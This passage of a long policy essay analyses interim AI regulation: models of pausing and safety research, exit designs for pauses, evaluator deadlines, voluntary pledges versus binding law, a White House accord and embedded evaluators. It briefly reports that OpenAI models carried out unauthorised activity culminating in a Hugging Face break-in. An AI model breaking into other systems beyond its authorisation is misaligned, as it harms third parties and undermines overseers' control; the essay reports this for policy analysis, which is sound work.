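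Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to reduce it by a factor of 57. In Gan's model, that takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of safety knowledge. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, it gains 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

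The deadline allows 18 months for the takeoff at full speed and 12 months of delay, or 30 months in total. Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan derives his figure, which he calls the fitted productivity, from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a cap on assessed risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

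Reaching 0.57 is not enough to keep the promises, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy called learn-then-replay, which does include development. For 12 months the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capability. Then it follows the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute and puts the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario.

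Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because services are worth much more in the later years. If the government can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk is still 8 percent. In that case, the lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers.

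The 13 percent figure is probably too low. Gan assumes compute keeps growing regardless of the rule, but a company with nothing to sell for two and a half years would struggle to pay for four times as many chips each year. The cheaper version is more believable because the company returns to serving customers after less than eight months.

### If safety research is less productive

If the productivity of safety research is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises. The government has to accept more danger each month, accept a longer delay, or wait for better safety methods. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work. Safety research also has to be more productive if its findings go out of date. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models become more capable, learn-then-replay needs productivity above the fitted value.

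If a government has promised only a ceiling, its interim measure would keep getting longer. In Gan's simulation, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling is delayed 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. Companies that expect this would press the government to raise the ceiling.

Rules that fix how companies use their compute avoid such surprises about dates, but under these rules the risk depends on how well safety research works. If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the delay only adds exposure. Under the same assumption, a 21-month lag on the models used for AI research raises it by 16.8 points.

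A year-long pause at the start does better even in this case. If labs restart at their usual research share, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, the opposite of what the overhang argument predicts. The early models labs hold during the pause are fairly safe, and afterwards labs spend less time at each dangerous level because they have more compute.

The disagreement is about whether moving faster makes each step more dangerous. Gan assumes that the danger of training stronger models depends on how far a lab advances, not how fast. The overhang argument depends on a company in a hurry making more mistakes and noticing fewer of them. Gan accepts that catch-up growth could raise the risk if this is true. It probably is true to some extent, since OpenAI took weeks to recognise the significance of its models' unauthorised activity before the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good reason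 to cap the speed of the restart even if catching up appears harmless in Gan's model.

### When to pause

Gan expresses the value of pausing for one extra month as

v = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model while waiting. At the start of the takeoff, with the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research, v = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. A month's pause therefore removes about 0.117 of the 1.386 in cumulative hazard.

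The benefit of pausing shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, because there is less danger left to prevent and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. In the 18-month takeoff, an extra month of pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. If the lab moves its research compute into safety work during the pause, the value of an extra month at the start rises to 0.255, and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If all compute serves customers, as in the AI Futures Project's pause, researchers learn at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

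There are still two reasons to wait before pausing. Better models may make safety research more productive, as Amodei argues, and findings from early models may not carry over to later ones. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which research compute goes to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff but early findings keep all their value, pausing at once is still best. If early findings lose half their value but productivity stays the same, the best start is month 2.1, which is barely better than starting immediately. If both happen, the best start is month 9.2, and the risk falls to 27 percent instead of 30.

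Three percentage points is a small gain for a large timing risk. Half the capability range falls in the last three months, so officials who think they are at month nine might be near the end. A late pause also can't undo danger that has already occurred, and at full speed the hazard passes Gan's ceiling at about month 13.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a late pause. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who will all die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. On that view, every year of delay means more deaths, and even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment,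 which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

Häggström, who wants the labs to stop now, regards Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose lives to count. In introducing the paper, Bostrom warns that he has left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, which would give weight to all the people who might live in future. Counting them would make a long delay look much less bad compared with extinction.

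A pause just before deployment also protects the public only if the danger begins at deployment, which it did not in the Hugging Face incident.

### Limits that move with the evidence

Gan assumes that the government commits to a plan at the start, but the limit could instead change as officials learn more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who is unsure whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. People can learn which it is by scaling it up or by waiting for its effects to become clear. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays any benefits. The firm developing the technology knows at least as much as the regulator and is willing to take more risk than the public would like, because it captures a large share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

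Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up, at the level the regulator would choose given the information available then. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do as it likes. They prove that no other policy guarantees the public a better result across every way the firm might learn and every degree of risk-taking the model allows.

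If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than set the pace directly, and the cap guarantees a result at least that good. If the firm has private information, it may stay below the cap. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than the public, anything that makes it hold back is also a good reason for the public to want restraint. The firm's private information therefore can't make the public worse off on average than if the regulator had set the pace.

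Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and is one the regulator will always want to keep. If a government instead promises in January that a pause will end in December, and tests in November reveal a serious danger, it will want to break the promise. Companies can foresee this, so they don't fully believe the date. An adaptive limit avoids this problem because it sets no end date.

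The proof covers a single firm. In a race, a developer may push ahead despite private doubts because it expects a rival to do the same, which makes its behaviour below the cap less reassuring. The theorems don't show how high the cap should be. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause looked premature, because stronger models had since caused no significant harm and scaling had taught researchers a great deal.

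### What each kind of exit rewards

Most proposed measures would end on a fixed date, lapse unless legislators renew them, or end once evidence shows it is safe to continue. A measure can also tighten automatically until a replacement is ready.

If an interim measure has a fixed end date, companies gain most by preparing to restart together on the first permitted day. The measure ends on that date even if safety research has gone badly.

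A sunset clause also sets a date but lets legislators renew the measure. To renew it, supporters have to assemble a new majority before that date, and opponents can block them by delaying the vote. AI Impacts' point about lasting coalitions suggests supporters will often succeed. But its examples include bans that stay in force until somebody repeals them, and it notes that sunset laws are uncommon. Companies facing a close vote have reason to prepare for both outcomes and to spend heavily on lobbying.

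Releasing companies from a measure once they produce enough evidence rewards the safety programme in the opening example. The strength of the reward depends on whether officials release companies one at a time or all together. If Alder alone can restart early, it gains a lead over its competitors as well as three months of profit, so it has a stronger reason to do the research but also to exaggerate the results. If everyone restarts together, each company may wait for the others to pay for the research. The measure could also last indefinitely if nobody can agree on what evidence is enough. Anthropic's delay to its next round of pretraining can also end on evidence, but Anthropic itself judges that evidence.

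Automatic tightening discourages companies from delaying a permanent law. If the largest permitted training run shrinks every six months until the law takes effect, a developer that stalls the law faces a stricter limit. Better algorithms are another reason to tighten. They let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit gradually loses its effect, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper suggests that an expert panel could revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. Developers would then have a reason to hide efficient methods and to finish large training runs just before each reduction.

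| Exit | If nobody acts | What companies gain from near the end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The measure ends | Stored chips, data and ideas | Everyone restarts at once, whatever the danger |
| Sunset with renewal | The measure lapses | Lobbying against renewal while preparing to restart | The result depends on politics at one moment |
| Release on evidence | The measure continues | Safety research and favourable test results | Companies may distort the evidence, or officials may never accept it |
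| Automatic tightening | The measure becomes stricter | Agreeing on a replacement and hiding efficiency gains | Companies rush before each step, and the limit may become too strict |

AI Impacts advises governments to decide what will follow a cap on training compute before they impose it. It prefers moving to safety audits or raising the cap gradually over letting the cap end abruptly. Gan's model supports the same advice. Lifting the restriction when the evidence supports it, then capping the research share and raising that cap in steps, would reward safety work and leave companies little to gain from stockpiling. But this approach needs an evaluator who can judge the evidence in time.

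### When the evaluator misses the deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because of limited staff, hardware "or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

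In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

The choice between these defaults changes how a developer treats the evaluator. Suppose CAISI has 60 days to test Alder's new model. CAISI has a 90 percent chance of finishing if Alder answers questions promptly and a 50 percent chance if Alder answers slowly. A finished evaluation has a 40 percent chance of finding a problem that would cost Alder $30 million in repairs and lost sales, so the average cost to Alder of a finished evaluation is $12 million.

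Under OpenAI's rule, slow answers make CAISI 40 percentage points less likely to finish its evaluation and save Alder an average of 0.4 × $12 million = $4.8 million. Suppose instead that a missed deadline brings a 30-day extension in which CAISI always finishes, and that each day of delay costs Alder $1 million. Alder can then no longer avoid the evaluation by answering slowly, and doing so costs it an average of 0.4 × $30 million = $12 million. Alder does better by cooperating and by supporting a larger budget for CAISI.

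A fixed end date for a pause would make the problem worse, because several companies would submit new models at about the same time. CAISI would then be most likely to miss its deadlines when the largest jump in capability reached the public.

Extensions are also risky, because an evaluator that can always take more time may never decide. OpenAI's rule protects developers from that delay, and Khan accepts the value of not letting a single government body stand between a company and its customers. Anthropic's competing proposal would go further than an extension by letting the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests. A law could limit CAISI to one fixed-length extension and stop the clock while the developer owes CAISI information. The developer would then gain nothing by stalling, and CAISI could not postpone a decision indefinitely.

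## Whether a stopgap brings lasting law nearer or puts it off

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal evaluation laws, but Congress has not passed one, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures in the meantime. A weak early measure, such as a voluntary pledge, can make a stricter one easier to adopt later (ratcheting) or reduce the demand for it (crowding out). The same pledge can do both, so a government that accepts it has to judge which effect will be larger.

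### Two effects of the same pledge

Ratcheting works partly by lowering the added cost of a later law for companies that have already signed a pledge. Suppose Alder has signed one and pays outside auditors $20 million a year, while its competitor Birch has done neither. A law requiring audits would cost Alder only another $2 million a year in paperwork. It would also bring Alder $5 million a year in sales from Birch, which could no longer undercut it. Alder would therefore gain $3 million a year from a law that would have cost it $22 million a year if it had never signed. The pledge also leaves a future regulator with experienced auditors and written procedures to copy.

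But a pledge can satisfy people who would otherwise have campaigned for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of this. Citizens have to spend money informing themselves and organising before they can press for regulation. Companies move first, and if they voluntarily clean up just enough, organising is no longer worth the cost. In a simplified version, let B be the harm that a law would prevent, b the part of it that companies prevent voluntarily, p the chance that a campaign succeeds, and c its cost. Citizens campaign only if

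p(B − b) > c

Suppose a law would prevent $100 million of harm, and a campaign for it costs $30 million and has a 60 percent chance of success. With no pledge from companies, the campaign is worth $60 million on average, so citizens go ahead. If companies voluntarily prevent half the harm, the law would prevent only another $50 million. The campaign is then worth $30 million on average, no more than it costs, so citizens don't campaign.

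The public may still be better off, because it gets $50 million of protection at no cost, whereas campaigning would have brought it an average of $30 million after costs. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which companies and citizens both gain. They also found that US companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

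The public loses if the pledge achieves less than people think. If companies seem to prevent half the harm but prevent only a tenth, citizens still don't campaign, and they end up with $10 million of protection. The public also loses if companies later abandon the pledge. A factory that has installed a cleaner process will usually keep using it, but an AI company can withdraw a promise in a day, after the campaign has broken up.

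The same formula can represent ratcheting, because a pledge that trains auditors and wins over some companies makes a campaign cheaper and more likely to succeed. Suppose the pledge raises the chance of success, p, to 80 percent and lowers the campaign's cost, c, to $20 million. A campaign for the remaining $50 million of protection then has an expected benefit of $40 million, which exceeds its cost, so citizens go ahead after all.

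Experiments outside AI support the idea that pledges reduce demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could choose a mild alternative, signing households up for green energy by default. Telling people how little the alternative would achieve helped remove the effect.

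Full membership therefore makes the public more willing to do without a law. It also removes Alder's reason to want one, because no competitor is left outside the pledge to undercut it. Although a common rule works best when it covers everyone, a voluntary pledge that does so may be the kind most likely to delay a law.

If ratcheting is the stronger effect in AI, we would expect legislators to copy the pledges into bills and the companies that signed to support those bills. If crowding out is stronger, we would expect companies to make pledges when a law looks likely, offer them as a substitute for it, and weaken them once the threat of legislation has passed.

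### From company frameworks to binding law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, with help from outside experts, and protect unreleased models from theft. They intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. Trump later revoked the order, which showed that a president can relax requirements a predecessor imposed by executive order.

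Company safety frameworks have lasted longer. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

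Both the EU and California then wrote frameworks into their rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to adopt one. Signing is optional, but the code describes a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

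The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. SB 53 uses the same term, and both texts apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The draft would add outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, which Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican, called a "non-starter".

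This is good evidence of ratcheting. In under three years, a practice that one company invented became a shared promise, a state law and a federal draft with stronger enforcement. But lawmakers have done less to make companies keep their promise to stop than their promise to publish. SB 53 contains no duty to halt a dangerous model. A tougher California bill, SB 1047, would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU code does ask developers to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, but it lets developers define "acceptable" in their own frameworks. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues more generally that AI providers increasingly set the standards against which others measure their systems. A pledge can therefore bring a law nearer while also limiting what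 the law contains.

The companies' behaviour was mixed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete. Alder wanted Birch bound for the same reason. Meta had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges but refused to sign the EU code. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such a federal agreement would be voluntary, so OpenAI was proposing that a voluntary commitment should count as compliance with a law, much as the theory of crowding out predicts.

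Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to stop training is the clearest case of a promise weakening before a law could replace it. The company still has a safety policy, but it gave up the part that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage in the race. This matters because a pledge gives companies a reason to support a law only while they feel unable to abandon the pledge. Alder, for example, gains $3 million from an audit law only if it would keep paying its auditors anyway. If it can dismiss them whenever it likes, the law again costs it $22 million compared with having no audits.

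SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic changed its policy. The law lets a company make a similar change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic dropped its promise while the Trump administration was still reducing federal oversight, and took new unilateral steps in November, after a summer of security incidents had led to demands for regulation. This timing also fits the theory that companies make pledges to head off laws, but Anthropic's own explanation, competitive pressure, fits both decisions better. Amodei also asked for a law imposing longer waits on every developer, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

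### Federal vetting without a law

The executive order of June 2, 2026 was the Trump administration's first step towards reviewing frontier models before release. A draft that Politico published on May 22 had proposed a 90-day review. According to a consultant quoted by PPC Land, Trump was due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him on AI. Under the final order, the government asks for up to 30 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the order also encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access.

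Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* treats the order as typical soft law, rules that nobody can enforce in court. Such rules are quick to write and easy to change, and companies that help write them have less reason to fight them. The article warns that soft law was never meant to be permanent, and that relying on it indefinitely could produce a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the order and a national security memorandum from the same week as signs of a more cautious government. However, the memorandum also tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

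In practice the review became harder to refuse than it was on paper. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump took control of model releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", deciding what standards they must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It points out that Congress never explicitly authorised this and that almost all of it happened in secret. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, a group of senators wrote in a letter that OpenAI had limited public access to its GPT-5.6 model after discussions with the administration. They warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions from a "black-box" process might switch to Chinese models.

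An unpredictable interim measure can create demand for a law. A company that doesn't know the standard can't plan a release, and without a statute it has no clear right of appeal. In June OpenAI called on Congress to give evaluations a legal basis. By July 23, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes its own rules, but federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises it.

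Companies that ask for settled rules may not be asking for strict ones. OpenAI's proposal gives the evaluator no power to block a release, so a company that had just held back a product after talking to officials might face less interference under it than under the voluntary system. Corporate support for legislation is therefore an ambiguous sign of ratcheting, and the content of the bill matters as much as the company's support for it.

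Secrecy also makes an interim measure hard to copy. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review framework that his officials had prepared under the order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). State legislatures and Congress could build on the company frameworks because anyone could read them, but they cannot build on a confidential procedure, however well it works.

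### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". He signed it on September 29 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its commitments fill one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

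- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
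- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, so regulators already know how to inspect this structure. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they did not agree to limit the speed of research, so the accord would not slow the race in Gan's model.

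The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked about enforcement he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. That matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which makes it the federal agency best placed to act on a broken public promise.

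Only the accord's sentence about codifying the steps points towards a law. It sets no date and names no decision-maker, and the signatories add that they are committed to the steps in any case. The accord could therefore stay in place for years without anyone breaking it. The 2023 pledge was at least explicitly temporary, and the countries that signed Intelsat's interim agreements promised to negotiate permanent ones.

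The people who negotiated the accord don't agree on whether it is temporary. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets this as treating the job as done. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions open. For someone who wants self-regulation to last, it is an advantage that the accord has no route to legislation.

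On the day of the signing, an objection in the Senate blocked quick passage of a bill that would require developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release, half the period in the May draft of Trump's order. The Senate can pass a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. The bill's supporters can still try to win a vote, but that takes much longer.

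The accord and the bill's failure share a date, but that is weak evidence that the accord killed the bill. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and one senator's objection was enough to stop the bill, so it would probably have failed that day without the accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave other reasons for Congress's lack of progress, telling reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". The accord is more likely to have an effect later, when senators who oppose the next bill can point to six companies that have already promised to act.

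Companies had good reason to offer a pledge that month. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework for frontier models. Anthropic and Meta followed with disclosures of their own. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts a pledge after a surge of bills. But the same incidents would also have alarmed executives who sincerely wanted better controls, and the accord's language about models breaking into other systems suggests that it was a response to the incidents as well as to Congress.

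Lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies than the accord does. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company in this position may want a federal law that defines reasonable care. It may also be reluctant to commission a frank audit, since lawyers could use the findings against it. A law, unlike the accord, could remove that disincentive by making audits compulsory for everyone and limiting how courts may use them.

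### Evaluators inside the companies

The most useful thing a voluntary measure can leave behind may be people who know how to check an AI company. In its commentary on OpenAI's June proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the most important requirements depend on agreed methods for severe-risk evaluations, agreed measures of loss of control and of AI systems improving themselves, and a supply of certified assessors, none of which exist yet. The institute expects this work, which the proposal covers in single sentences, to take several years.

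Embedded evaluators can start on that work before a law passes. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had embedded six METR staff, whom it compared to bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined part of its work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

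These evaluators learn which records a developer keeps, which questions reveal a problem, and how long a proper review takes. Officials drafting an audit law need this information, and an agency could later hire the evaluators or certify their employers. METR's presence at both companies also helps, because it can compare their practices. There are still few evaluators. Six at each of the accord's six signatories would total 36, as many as the European Commission's evaluation unit had when its enforcement powers began.

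Evaluators learn less about enforcement from voluntary access. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public could not judge METR's conclusion from what remained. Evaluators who can lose their access also have a reason to avoid serious disputes with the developer, whereas a statutory inspector could demand the records and show them to a court in confidence.

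Companies could also cite the evaluators as a reason to delay legislation. A company can tell legislators that independent experts already work in its offices, which sounds more reassuring than a written promise. Evaluators can limit this effect by listing in each report what they asked to see and were refused, so that readers can see what a law would add.

### How to tell which effect is winning

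The order of events doesn't show whether a stopgap speeds up or delays lasting law. A frightening incident increases demand for both pledges and laws, so a law that follows a pledge might have arrived sooner without it. If a bill fails after a pledge, that doesn't prove the pledge blocked it, since most bills fail.

A more revealing test would be a bill that turned the accord's four layers into law, with penalties but no other new duties. The companies have said they are committed to these controls anyway, so compliance should cost them little more. If they support the bill even without relief from state laws, that would be strong evidence of ratcheting. If they reply that the accord makes the bill unnecessary, or ask Congress to count membership of the accord as compliance, the accord is crowding out legislation. Support may vary among the six companies, and if Alder's reasoning is right,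 those that have spent most on audits should support the bill most strongly.

Researchers could measure the effect on the public by repeating the environmental experiments on AI policy. They would describe the accord to a randomly chosen half of the people in a survey, then ask everyone whether they want a binding law. Lower support among those told about the accord would be evidence that it crowds out support for a law. Another group could be told about the accord and also that it has no penalties and doesn't slow research. If support recovered in that group, advocates of a law would have a reason to welcome the accord while saying plainly how little it does.

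Quiet periods will be more useful than crises for telling ratcheting from crowding out. After an incident, companies will strengthen their controls whether they want to avoid a law or prepare for one. The two groups should behave differently once public attention moves elsewhere and no bill is close to passing. Under ratcheting, evaluators keep their access, outside audits continue, and CAISI's budget and staff grow. Under crowding out, companies narrow the evaluators' scope, let audits lapse and drop their most burdensome promises, as Anthropic did in February.

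## Choosing what comes first

Early measures can help or hinder later ones, so their order affects how strict the final regime can be. Climate researchers call this policy sequencing. They study it because governments have rarely managed to start with a high carbon price, the policy most economists recommend.

### How early steps change later ones

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes four barriers to strict climate policy: its cost, political opposition from the groups that would pay, weak institutions, and continued pollution by other countries. In the paper's model, a policy can be only as strict as the tightest barrier allows. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, cost would allow a strictness of 7, political opposition 3, institutions 5 and pollution abroad 6. The strictest possible policy is then 3. If an early measure wins enough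 supporters to raise the political limit to 8, the maximum rises only to 5, because institutions are now the tightest barrier.

German solar power is one of the examples in Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024). In 2000 it needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Guaranteed prices created a protected market in which manufacturers learned to cut costs, and the new companies and their investors came to defend the policy. Germany later raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20 to 30 percent, then added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050. *Step-by-Step* calls this kind of feedback a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey.

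But supporters of an early policy can oppose the next one. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies resist a stricter carbon price that would replace their subsidies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, also warn of excess profits and of lock-in, where a flawed early policy becomes too entrenched to replace.

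Early subsidies don't remove the need for restrictions either. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues, compares starting with subsidies and starting with penalties in a model of the United States. The subsidy-first path still needed penalties of similar size later to reach the same long-term cut in emissions.

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. To show that sequencing worked, researchers must establish that a barrier existed, that an earlier policy helped to remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues admit that this is very hard to do rigorously and present Germany and California as sources of hypotheses.

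### Which conditions carry over to AI

What an agency learns in one role carries over well to the next. California's Air Resources Board had spent decades regulating air quality before it took on climate policy, so it already had expert staff and a working relationship with the legislature. An AI agency that had tested models for two years would have a similar advantage when it began enforcing a limit.

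The advice to avoid vetoes at first also applies. The EU chose emissions trading over a carbon tax largely because a tax needed the consent of every member state. In the United States, a president can act by executive order when Congress is deadlocked, but the next president can revoke the order unless Congress has made the measure law.

AI governance can rely less on falling costs than climate policy could. Cheaper solar panels made strict climate policy cheaper. AI may make audits cheaper too, but the cost of slowing down probably rises as models become more valuable. The political balance may also shift against limits. Renewable energy companies grew along with climate policy, whereas the AI companies that a limit would restrain are growing much faster than the auditors who would gain from one.

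The biggest difference is time. Eleven years passed between Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 and its decision to build an energy system based on renewables. The AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. If a plan with three one-year stages began at the same time as the takeoff, it would still be in its second stage when the takeoff ended. Early steps can therefore help only if governments take them before the takeoff or if the steps produce results within months.

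### Capacity before restriction

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid strict AI rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard against theft. Audits would follow once reporting worked. Winter and Bullock support almost unlimited spending on this because they think even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth its cost.

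Supporters of building government capacity before restricting AI want to start at once, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting legal powers take years. They would hold back on restrictions because governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

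IFP recommends a similar order in its 23 proposals. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI would place some of its staff inside frontier developers and draft the risk thresholds and plans that IFP's version of pacing depends on. IFP does not ask the government or the companies to commit to these plans yet. Some of its other proposals would reduce the need for limits. For example, if defenders could patch software flaws quickly, the public could tolerate more capable models before a slowdown became necessary.

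The main objection is that the moment to act may pass before anyone uses the new capacity. The AI Futures Project worries that AI may already have reached more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has automated software engineering. The government may also have changed its mind about acting by then.

Suppose clear warning signs appear 12 months before AI becomes dangerous, and a competent agency takes 24 months to build. A government that waits for the signs will have its agency a year too late, so Winter and Bullock are right about starting early. But an agency alone doesn't restrict anyone. If officials need four months to agree on what the signs mean and Congress needs another ten to pass a law, the limit arrives two months late, however good the agency is. If Congress had already passed a law that takes effect at a set threshold, officials would still need the four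 months, but the agency could then issue the order in one month, and the limit would arrive seven months early.

A standby law of this kind would answer much of the objection. Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules as one flexible design, but they leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. A standby law carries some of the same risk, which Congress could reduce with a narrow trigger and a time limit.

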